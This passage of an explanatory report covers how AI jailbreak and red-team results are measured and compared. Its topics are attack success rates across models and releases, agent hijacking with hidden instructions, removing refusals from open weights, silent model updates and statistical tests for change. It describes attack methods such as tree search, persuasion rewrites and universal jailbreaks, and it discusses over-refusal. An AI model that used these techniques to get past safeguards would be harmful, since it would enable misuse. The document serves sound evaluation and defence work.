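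The leading open-weight model committed violations on 44% of prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the two best were below 1%. The gap is much too large to be sampling noise, but 44% is one model's rate, the highest of the six, and doesn't describe open-weight models in general. Oathout and colleagues also recommend testing models as coding agents that write and run programs, because attackers use them that way and a single-message test can't show how the models would compare in that role.

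Scale sells red-teaming to frontier developers, other companies and public bodies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such testing matters. Some of its potential customers also make the closed models that did well. These interests don't show that the results are wrong, but they are good reasons for an independent group to repeat the tests.

The cyber category is too broad to describe with one refusal rate. In CAISI's July 2026 assessment, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that required an agent to develop working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. These tasks did not state a malicious purpose.

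In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the US models but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI graded these answers for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a model could score as unsafe for giving detailed but wrong answers.

CAISI also tried to hijack agents with hidden instructions. For each model and type of task, it used one set of scenarios to choose the best of 31 public attacks, then measured that attack's success on another set. None of the selected attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US ones.

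CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, later assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or other offensive operations. This cannot show that US safeguards are better, because the evaluators switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. A stronger model that has been jailbroken may be more useful to an attacker than a weaker one that helps freely.

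The US government has a political interest in these comparisons. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* notes that the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation was part of President Trump's AI Action Plan, which requires federal evaluation of foreign AI. GovCon Exec quotes an official who said the results show why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A November 2026 House Homeland Security Committee report on Chinese models recommends building an American open-weight alternative.

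However, not all of CAISI's findings serve that purpose. It reported that public hijacking attacks never worked on GLM-5.2 and that the model refused most malicious cyber requests. It also described its test settings in enough detail for readers to see where the comparison is uneven.

One such problem is that nationality and openness overlap. All the US models in CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 were closed and all the Chinese ones were open-weight, so the results cannot show whether a gap comes from Chinese training methods, the absence of a developer's filters, or both. The 2025 evaluation was a little better because, as CADE notes, its four US models included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

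### Filters and removable safeguards

A closed model usually reaches users behind filters that inspect requests and responses. If a model complies with 20% of attacks and a filter blocks 95% of those responses, 1% of attacks succeed. A second model that complies with 10% of attacks but has no filter would look ten times worse, even though its training produces more refusals. Scale's rates of under 1% could come from good training, good filters or both.

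Testing both models with the same filter, and again without any filter, would separate the two effects. For closed models, this requires the developer's cooperation. Outsiders can add a filter to an open-weight model themselves, but it may not be the one the developer uses. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out that the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation did not use the developer's own service. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 didn't either, so neither covers any filters the developers add there.

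Attackers can also modify open weights to remove a model's tendency to refuse, a technique called abliteration. CAISI therefore treats its jailbreak results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easy misuse is. In The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the UK's AI Security Institute calls open weights "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A low jailbreak rate is still useful to a company that runs an unmodified open-weight model for customers who can only send it prompts, but it gives little reassurance about someone who downloads the weights to misuse them.

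### Reasoning, language and harmless requests

Many models have a setting that lets them reason at length before answering, and it can affect their safety, as it did in Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with maximum reasoning, so a company that uses a lower setting may see different behaviour.

Reasoning also creates more text for a judge to check. Ubicloud, a cloud company, reports cases where an open-weight model's visible answer was safe but its reasoning contained the forbidden material. Benchmarks that grade only the answer count these as passes. The evidence is fairly weak. Ubicloud's post promotes an added layer of safeguards, and the company used Claude Opus 4.8 to help run and write the study, even though Opus 4.8 was also the closed model in the comparison. But the problem matters for any system that shows users its reasoning.

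The language of a test can affect how models from different countries compare. A model trained to refuse mainly in Chinese may refuse less reliably in English, and a US developer's model may refuse less reliably in Chinese. An English-only test would suit a company with English-speaking customers, but it could not show which model is safer for users in both China and the US.

A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Refusing too much is a particular problem in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. Oathout and colleagues count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, and write four versions of each topic to check that a model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Scale Labs, Scale's research group, found that models seemed somewhat more willing to help defenders who described an attack already under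 way. This advantage disappeared when the request used attack-related vocabulary or stated that the user had authorisation.

Model families may get a reputation for being too cautious partly by chance. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the pretraining run accounted for about 72% of the variation in how often models answered harmless prompts, and the data recipe accounted for 12%.

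## Establishing which version of a model was tested

A red-team result applies only to the system the testers attacked, and a model's name is often not enough to identify that system. A developer can retrain the model, rewrite its instructions or adjust its filters without changing its name. If two tests of "the same model" disagree, the cause could be the attacks, the judge, chance or a change in the system.

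### What can change behind a name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes changes to the model from changes to the system around it. A developer changes the model by training it further, or by storing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) less precisely to save money. The developer can change the surrounding system by altering the hidden instructions the model receives, the filters, the tools and documents it can use, the computing budget for each answer, or the rules that route requests to one model or another. A company's chatbot may also run a different version from its API, the interface through which other programs send requests. The paper calls a change a silent update if it materially affects users and the developer does not publicly tie it to a named version and date.

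A model's name can be especially misleading when some queries are routed to a different model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its safeguards passed queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Someone who asked Fable 5 for help with a cyberattack might have been testing how Opus 4.8 responds. The weights don't identify the system either, because Anthropic also offers the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. The company also said it was working to reduce the safeguards' false alarms as quickly as it could, so Fable 5's resistance to attack could change while its name and weights stayed the same.

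Some changes are accidents. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the instructions given to Grok on X. That year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic also degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

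### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model. An alias is a name that may point to different snapshots over time, such as "deepseek-chat" in DeepSeek's API. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) shows that this alias pointed to a version of DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024, V2.5 that September, V3 in December and V3.2 a year later. Abraham and Bucknall count ten releases under the alias in 19 months. In April 2026, DeepSeek pointed it to V4-Flash and announced that it would discontinue the name in July.

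DeepSeek published the date of each change, so a reader who knows when a test took place can look up which version was tested. But a red team test that ran from September 20 to September 30, 2025 would have attacked three versions under one name, because DeepSeek switched models on September 22 and again on September 29.

Developers can change the model behind a name even if the name includes a version number. On July 31, 2026, DeepSeek replaced the model behind "deepseek-v4-flash" with one with the same architecture and size but new post-training, the stage in which developers usually teach a model what to refuse. On September 10 it retired that model and began routing the name to V4.1 Flash, the third model to use the name within about six weeks.

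Anthropic's names used to work in a similar way. According to Anthropic's 2025 *Models overview*, names without a date were aliases that moved to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release. Since the 4.6 generation, however, Anthropic has used undated names, such as "claude-sonnet-4-6", for fixed snapshots. Abraham and Bucknall mistakenly give that name as an example of an alias, although elsewhere they correctly describe that generation's names as fixed.

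Even a snapshot fixes only the weights. Anthropic warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model can change, occasionally causing minor differences in behaviour. A difference that is minor for most customers could greatly affect the results of a jailbreak test, which partly measures those classifiers.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a model whose behavior changed between June and August 2026, even though the researchers used the most specific model name available. The model began refusing two test questions about veterinary matters. One measure of bias halved while a related one did not change, so an average of several measures could have hidden the difference.

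### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall examined how well outsiders can follow such changes. They scored nine companies that offer their own models and seven services that host models from several developers. Their scorecard has 29 questions, plus four more for hosts, on topics such as version names, change logs and safety evaluations. One person scored the companies and services using public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author checked whether the evidence justified each score.

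| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Offers model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents names that customers can pin to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes a map from aliases to snapshots | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its change log | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot in a safety evaluation | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the model served is the one evaluated | 0 of 9 |

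OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 doesn't specify which snapshot of the model produced its safety results. It reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Anthropic is the only company that names a snapshot, and its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version. But some of the card's dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards.

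The model version behind a chatbot is even harder to identify. None of the seven companies with both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot is running. A regulator who jailbreaks one of these chatbots therefore can't tell whether the result applies to products built on the company's API.

The average score was 16.4 points out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. Cohere and AI21 have no comparable chatbot, so their maximum was 35, which makes Cohere's 22 points a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI's 23. Small differences in the ranking deserve little weight because nobody measured how often two people would assign the same scores. Access to Meta's API was restricted for part of the study.

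The scores measure what companies disclose, so a low score is not evidence of an unsafe model or of misconduct. They also include points for things like how much notice customers get before a model is retired. The last two rows of the table matter more than the total for interpreting a red-team result.

Better identification is technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosts, labels each deployment with a hash, a code calculated from its contents that changes if the contents do. Customers can use the hash to select an older deployment, but they have to trust Replicate to run the version they selected. Testers who run open weights on their own computers can calculate the hash themselves, which is an advantage of the way CAISI tested GLM-5.2.

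### When a change should trigger a new test

AI rules often require developers to report or re-evaluate a "material" or "substantial" change, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that these terms rarely have a clear behavioural threshold. They propose three triggers, each with its own obligation.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
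| Behaviour | A large enough shift in responses to a broad, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the instructions, filters, tools, routing, computing budget or similar parts | Log and disclose the change within a set period |

If a developer loosens a filter to reduce false alarms without changing the weights, the component trigger applies immediately but only requires disclosure. The prompts in the safety set determine whether the developer must also repeat the evaluation.

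In the earlier example, a filter that blocked 95% of harmful responses cut a model's jailbreak success rate from 20% to 1%. If the loosened filter blocks only 80%, the rate rises to 4%. If the model complies with 1% of plain harmful requests without the filter, the success rate for those requests rises from 0.05% to 0.2%, which is one or two extra failures in a set of 1,000 prompts. If the safety set contains only plain requests, the capability trigger won't apply, and the fourfold increase in successful jailbreaks will only be logged. The behaviour trigger probably won't detect the change either if its prompts are mostly harmless, since the filter would rarely act on them.

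Including jailbreaks in the safety set would help, as long as the developer didn't tune the filter to those particular jailbreaks. Abraham and Bucknall recognise this risk and suggest replacing the prompts regularly or giving qualified outsiders access to private ones. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. The component trigger would also be hard to enforce, because outsiders can't see a filter and would depend on the developer to report any change to it.

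### How outsiders detect a change

Outsiders can look for changes by sending a system the same prompts at different times. A single different answer is weak evidence of a change when answers are partly random, so *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares two distributions of answers.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, developed a cheap version to catch resellers who secretly substitute another model. The same calculation can compare one service on two dates. They use five prompts that ask the model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have persistent preferences in such choices, and the preferences differ between models. The researchers collect 1,000 answers to each prompt from a trusted source, then 50 from the service they want to check. For each prompt, they calculate

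χ² = sum of (observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

where the expected counts are those that would result if both sets of answers came from the same distribution. Suppose that a model chose 7 in 600 of the 1,000 trusted answers but only 15 of the 50 new ones. Then χ² is about 17.7, and a difference at least this large would occur by chance only about three times in 100,000. The researchers combine the results for the five prompts in a way that gives most weight to the strongest evidence, so a change that affects one prompt isn't lost in the average.

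They set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. For the four models on which they measured accuracy at different sample sizes, more than 99.5% of the decisions were correct with 50 answers per prompt. This average gives equal weight to 15 substitutions and one unchanged model, so the false-alarm rate could have been as high as 8%, and the test must have missed fewer than 0.6% of substitutions. Each check cost less than five cents.

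Using fewer answers makes errors more common. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares models by the first token (a word or part of a word) of each answer. With about 120 queries, this method's false-alarm and miss rates were both 10.6%.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, daily checks of an unchanged system will produce about 18 a year. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) address this in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* by accumulating evidence over successive checks before declaring a change. In controlled trials, their monitor detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and less precise weights at the next hourly check. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

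Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 combinations of model and provider for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, so published weights don't guarantee that a host will keep serving a model unchanged. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two would not share details.

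In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues introduced a method for detecting model changes. It uses prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to begin the response, because even a tiny change in the weights can alter which word is more likely. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. A host's public log confirmed one of them, a switch from one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

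None of these methods can establish by itself what changed. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, altering the instructions or settings of an unchanged model often triggered a detection, but some large alterations never did. Prompts about letters and colours are also unlikely to reveal a new filter for biology requests. To find out whether an old red-team result still holds, testers also need to repeat some harmful requests and attacks.

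*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) first measured how much results vary when a model has not changed, then trained a model on harmful advice. The model became more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, but a single overall score would have missed this because the change was concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour.

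Measuring how much a model's responses normally vary first prevents testers from mistaking that variation for an update. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, asked a model to rank ten candidates and repeated 100 requests unchanged the next day. The ranking changed in 22 cases, although all the version information returned with the responses stayed the same. A follow-up found that repeats agreed about 80% of the time whether they were sent on the same day or a day apart, so the changes were not evidence of a silent update. One likely cause is that servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch slightly affects the calculations.

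### The minimum record

A test report needs at least five pieces of information to identify the target system.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | The name requested and the name returned with each response, or a hash of downloaded weights |
| Date | When each run started and finished, with a time for every response |
| Access route | The developer's API, its chatbot, a named host or the tester's own computers |
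| Settings | Instructions, temperature, reasoning level, length limit and available tools |
| Active safeguards | Filters and account restrictions, any fallback to another model, and which of these are unknown |

How testers access a model matters even when its name is the same. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with default content filters that OpenAI's own API does not apply. Unofficial resellers are riskier. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that answers from one reseller's supposed GPT-5 differed statistically from those of the official model.

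Testers should also check that the settings they request take effect. Zhu and Zhang found four cases where a provider's system did not behave as documented, including a length limit that responses exceeded 39-fold. A safeguard may also be off unless the tester turns it on. Since November 2026, DeepSeek has offered API customers an optional safety check that reviews both requests and responses, so results with and without it are for different systems.

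An AI judge needs the same record, since Zhu and Zhang's unstable rankings came from a model acting as a judge. Even a careful record will miss some changes. Testers can look for these by repeating a small set of attacks and harmless prompts at the start and end of each run. If the two sets of results differ by more than the normal variation, the run may have covered two different systems, and the saved times can help show which responses came from each.

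## Measuring change from one release to the next

When a developer releases a new version of a model, customers want to know whether it is harder to attack than the old one. Published attack success rates rarely show this, because testers have usually changed their attacks, judge or number of attempts between releases. Even with a full record of both systems, testers still have to choose how to compare them.

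### Old attacks, new attacks and linked editions

The easiest method is to save the attacks from the old version's test and run them on the new version. This shows whether the developer has fixed known weaknesses and whether previously fixed ones have returned. It reveals much less about how well the new version resists attacks designed for it.

Re-running old attacks can also show an improvement where there is none. Suppose a team tries 100 attacks on a model, and each has a 30% chance of working on any one try. About 30 work, and the team saves those. If it runs them again on the same, unchanged model, only about nine will work, and it will look as if the developer has fixed 70% of the flaws. To avoid this, the team should also save the attacks that failed, and run the whole set again on both versions.

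Another method is to have the same people mount new attacks on both versions, with equal budgets and half the team starting with each version. They bring the same skills and tools to both, so a difference in the results probably comes from the models. This method costs more, and it works only if the developer has neither retired the old version nor silently updated it. It also doesn't show how hard the old version was to break when it was new. If attackers have improved faster than safeguards, the new version may be more robust than the old one but still easier to break now than the old one was at its release.

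When a benchmark gets a new edition, testers can link the two editions by running some of the same models and attacks in both, much as exam boards repeat a few questions from one year to the next. Suppose attacks raise the rate of unsafe responses from five shared models by an average of 20 percentage points in the old edition and 13 in the new one. The models have not changed, so the 7-point fall comes from the test. If attacks raise the latest models' rate by an average of 8 points in the new edition, the apparent improvement from 20 to 8 is 12 points, but only about 5 of those come from the models.

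This calculation assumes that changing the test affects new models as much as the shared ones. The shared models offer a partial check. If their individual drops range from zero to 14 points, the five-point improvement may not be real. Attacks that appear in both editions can also link them, as long as developers have not trained their models on those attacks.

### Matching results request by request

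Suppose that testers send the same 264 requests to two versions of a model, using the same attack and one attempt per request. The attack succeeds on 26 requests with the old version (9.8%) and 16 with the new one (6.1%). If the testers treat these as two separate samples, they can calculate

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, p is the combined rate of 8.0% and n is 264. The result is about 1.6. If the versions were equally vulnerable, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 11% of the time, so the evidence of improvement is weak.

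But both versions received the same requests, so the testers can also compare the results one request at a time.

| | New version: attack succeeds | New version: attack fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version: attack succeeds | 14 | 12 | 26 |
| Old version: attack fails | 2 | 236 | 238 |
| Total | 16 | 248 | 264 |

The result was the same for 250 requests, and these provide no evidence that either version is safer. If the versions were equally vulnerable, each of the other 14 requests would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The chance of two or fewer heads in 14 tosses is

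(1 + 14 + 91) ÷ 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.0065

Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.013. Statisticians call this calculation the exact McNemar test. The evidence of improvement is now much stronger, although the success rates are the same as before.

The table also shows two new failures that can't be seen in the totals. If all 26 attacks that worked on the old version had failed on the new one, and 16 others had succeeded instead, the rates would still be 9.8% and 6.1%, but the p-value would be about 0.16. In either case, a team that had saved only the 26 successful attacks would have missed every new failure.

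Some of the 14 changes may be due to chance, because models' responses are partly random. The test allows for this when it compares the versions overall, but it cannot identify which changes are real. The testers could investigate this by repeating those 14 requests several times on each version. The test also assumes that the requests are independent. If the 264 requests were rewordings of a few questions, the evidence would be weaker than the p-value would indicate.

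### Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

A new release can be less robust than the one before it. Franco (2026) found this among Anthropic models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the same study that showed fixed templates almost never working. Nicola Franco heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin. The lab is independent of Anthropic and develops HackAgent, the open-source tool used to run the attacks. The original study, from June 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Franco added Fable 5.1 some months later.

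All three models faced two types of attack on the same 7,826 harmful requests. The first was tree search, an automated method that had been the study's most successful. In the second, an attacking model rewrote each request once, using a persuasion technique such as an appeal to authority, and got no feedback. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, agreed that it had worked.

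| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Successes from all attacks | 1,315 | 620 | 1,282 |
| Types of attack used | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The combined success rate halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled in Fable 5.1. (Franco's text at one point calls persuasion the strongest attack on Fable 5.1, but the table puts tree search slightly ahead.)

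The raw counts show slightly fewer successful attempts against Fable 5.1 than against Opus 4.8, but only because Fable 5.1 faced half as many types of attack. Dividing each count by the total number of attempts would exaggerate Fable 5.1's relative vulnerability, because Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each faced about 47,000 attempts with fixed templates, nearly all of which failed. Including those attempts would lower Opus 4.8's rate to about 2% and make Fable 5.1 look four times as vulnerable as Opus 4.8, instead of 1.4 times.

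The change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 differed by category. In the child safety category, the success rate of tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. For criminal and economic requests, the success rate of persuasion rose from 0.5% to 15.7%. Opus 4.8 was the weakest of the three models on cybersecurity, with a success rate of 9.2% for both attacks combined, compared with 0.3% for Fable 5 and 1.2% for Fable 5.1. A company worried mainly about cyber misuse would therefore have gained by moving from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1, even though the overall rate rose.

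How far the improvement reversed depends on how many of the five judges must agree that an attack succeeded. If one is enough, attacks succeed slightly less often against Fable 5.1 than against Opus 4.8 (9.9% against 10.4%). If all five must agree, they succeed about three times as often against Fable 5.1 (4.1% against 1.4%). Fable 5 is the most robust of the three models at every threshold, so the regression from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 appears whichever threshold is used.

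A more serious problem is that the attacker changed between the two rounds. Franco used one open-weight Qwen model to attack Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer one to attack Fable 5.1. A better attacker would make Fable 5.1 look weaker than it is. Franco argues that the new attacker can't explain the whole change, because a better attacker should have raised the success rates of both attacks by similar proportions and should not have made the model look safer on child safety. The first argument is not very strong, because a persuasion attack depends entirely on one well-written message, and a better attacker might therefore improve it more than a search that can recover from bad drafts. Franco considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would show how much of the change came from the attacker, but nobody has done it.

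For Fable 5.1, the tree search also used a different model to select apparent successes for the judges. The judges confirmed 94% of those selected for Fable 5.1, compared with 54% for Opus 4.8 and 60% for Fable 5. The new selecting model may have been stricter. If so, it probably also discarded some real successes, which would make Fable 5.1's attack success rate too low.

The models also differed in how often they responded. Opus 4.8 returned nothing for 9% of attempts, Fable 5 for 44% and Fable 5.1 for 24%. Among the attempts that got a response, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 against tree search mostly because it responded less often. Success rates for persuasion still differed among the attempts that got a response, at 3.1% on Opus 4.8, 0.7% on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable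 5.1.

An attacker who gets no response has failed, so the rates for all attempts are the better measure of protection. The rates among responses are meant to show how a model behaves when it responds, but each model left different prompts unanswered, so these rates cover different prompts for different models.

Even if the regression is real, it could come from chance variation between training runs rather than from worse training methods at Anthropic. The experiment with 150 small models showed that repeating the same training can change a model's average vulnerability by several points.

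### Security flaws in generated code

Regressions also occur in the code that models write for ordinary users. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) followed seven model families through three successive releases each. It shows how the design of a test can determine which families seem to improve, although it was not a red-teaming study, since nobody tried to manipulate the models.

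Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum gave 32 models the same 119 programming tasks and collected 100 programs per task from each model. One set of tests checked whether each program worked, and another checked whether it was secure by giving it a hostile input. The researchers measured the gap between how often a model produces a working program and how often it produces one that is also secure. With one attempt per task, the gap is the share of programs that work but are insecure. Extra attempts help the user here, rather than an attacker, and with 50 attempts the gap is the share of tasks for which the model produces a working program but never one that is also secure.

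The table shows the change in the gap, in percentage points, from the first release in each of four families. A negative number means the gap narrowed, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Family | Middle release, 1 attempt | Newest release, 1 attempt | Middle release, 50 attempts | Newest release, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | −6.5* | −2.7 | −11.4* | −10.7* |
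| OpenAI | −20.5* | −17.5* | −18.1* | −14.8* |
| Qwen | +0.5 | −5.0* | +7.4* | −3.3 |
| Z.ai | −1.4 | −4.6* | +4.2* | −7.7* |

Google's newest model shows a clear improvement over its first with 50 attempts but not with one, while the reverse is true for Qwen. The middle releases of Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot got significantly worse, but only with 50 attempts. Anyone who compared only the first and newest releases would have missed these declines.

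These reversals are possible because the two measures respond to different changes. Suppose a model writes 100 programs for a task, and only one both works and is secure. The estimated chance of getting such a program is 1% with one attempt and 50% with 50 attempts. If none of the next release's 100 programs qualifies, the first estimate falls by 1 percentage point and the second by 50. The middle releases seem to have lost the ability to write secure code for some tasks where earlier releases had rarely done so.

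The researchers tested every release on the same tasks, and their statistical model accounts for this, much like the request-by-request comparison above. But they made 28 comparisons with a 5% threshold for each, so one or two would probably have appeared significant by chance even if no family had changed. Moonshot's middle release (p = 0.016) is therefore weaker evidence of a change than OpenAI's improvement (p-values below 0.001). The releases within a family were also not always the same kind of product. Qwen's middle release, for example, was specialised for code.

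An overall improvement can hide regressions on particular weaknesses. When models had one attempt, OpenAI's gap narrowed more than any other family's, but its newest models sometimes wrote C code that reads memory outside the intended bounds, which GPT-4o never did in this test. In one task, the newest leading models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek replaced a plain text search with a more flexible search pattern, which was less secure because an attacker who controls the pattern can make the program use up the computer's resources. The evidence on individual weaknesses is limited because some have only one or two tasks.

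The tasks are public and older than most of the models, which may have been trained on them. This could make newer models look better than they are but would not normally make them look worse, so on a public test like this one, a regression is more convincing than an improvement of the same size.

Google no longer offers Gemini 1.5, so Santos de Moura and colleagues compared it with later Gemini models by reusing results that the benchmark's creators had collected. They could make this comparison task by task only because the creators had saved more than the overall scores.

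### Two editions of the MLCommons benchmark

In version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, from October 2025, attacks increased the rate of unsafe responses from text-only systems by an average of 19.8 percentage points. In version 1.0, a year later, the increase was 7.57 points. Maple and colleagues warn against treating this difference as direct evidence that models have become safer. The models, the requests, the attacks and the judge all changed between the editions.

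MLCommons made large changes to its benchmark between versions 0.5 and 1.0. Version 0.5 covered 39 models, some of which may have been tested only with images, while version 1.0 covered eight text models. To measure how text systems behave without a jailbreak, MLCommons used 1,200 requests in 12 categories for version 0.5 and 264 requests in 11 categories for version 1.0.

The choice of models alone could account for part of the fall. In version 1.0, the gap was about 21 points for the smaller models and close to zero for the larger ones, so including equal numbers of each would have raised the overall average to about 10 points without any change in the models. Maple and colleagues note that 21 points is close to the result from version 0.5. This doesn't show that small models have made no progress, because the requests, the attacks and the judge also differed between the two versions.

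MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports results without naming the models, so people outside the project can't link the two editions by looking for a model that appears in both.

MLCommons plans to again change the requests, attacks, judge and the way it selects models for version 1.1, but this time it would be easier to link the results to the previous version's. MLCommons has named the eight models in version 1.0, all of which have open weights, and has kept its prompts and the models' responses. It could test some of the old models in the new edition, run some of the old attacks on the new models, and have the new judge reassess the old responses.

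### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

When skilled attackers can break every model, success rates are no longer useful for tracking progress, but the time attackers need can still change. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of malicious requests and gets answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The institute found one in every system it had tested. The report was published on December 18, 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

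The report compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, without naming them. Both tests concerned biological misuse. The experts needed ten minutes to jailbreak the earlier system and more than seven hours to jailbreak the later one, about 40 times as long. They used a publicly known flaw on the earlier system but had to invent a new attack for the later one.

Two measurements are not enough to establish a trend. Computer Weekly described the increase as occurring "across multiple model generations", but the report compares only two systems and does not say that they came from the same developer. If they did not, part of the difference may have existed before the later system was released. The institute says that the report is not meant to compare specific models or developers.

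The differences between systems at any one time can be just as large. According to the institute, basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. The time needed also depends on the type of harm. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He also says that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Someone who had chosen two other systems, or another kind of harm, might have found no progress. The institute acknowledges that progress can look rapid or slight depending on what it measures.

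The 40-fold difference also depends heavily on whether a public jailbreak happened to work on the day of the test. If one had worked on the later system, the experts might have broken it in ten minutes too. The seven hours also reflect how long the experts took to invent the attack. Anyone with a copy could use it much faster, until the developer blocked it.

A newer model may be more capable without being harder to attack. The institute compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attack in its agent red-teaming competition with Gray Swan. Test scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute believes the effort developers put into safeguards matters much more.

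### When the attackers improve too

Davies points out that attackers and defenders develop together, which makes any series of expert times hard to interpret. Red-teamers gain experience, share methods and get better tools, including AI models that write attacks for them. If the institute's experts had become twice as fast between the two tests, they would have needed 14 hours for the later system at their earlier speed. The safeguards would then have improved by a factor of more than 80, rather than the reported 40.

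Other changes could have inflated the reported improvement. For example, the second test's testers might have been less experienced or had less information about the safeguards. The report gives one time for each system, so readers can't tell how much the time would vary between equally skilled experts.

Attackers' progress is a problem for some comparisons but not others. Testers need to hold attackers' skill constant to find out whether a developer's safeguards have improved. But if they want to know whether misuse has become harder, they should let attackers use the best methods available at each date, since real attackers will do the same. An increase from ten minutes to seven hours despite better attackers would suggest that safeguards have improved and misuse has become harder, if it held for more than two systems.

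The institute's later tests do not extend this series, because they concern cyber misuse and the two earlier results concern biological misuse. The institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, every round of testing up to the model's July 2026 launch found universal cyber jailbreaks. The institute developed some of them within hours, but its testers had extensive access that ordinary users lack.

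Evaluators could hold skill constant by recruiting new experts with similar experience and randomly assigning them to the old or the new system. Asking the original team to attack the old system again would work less well, because its members already know how they broke it.

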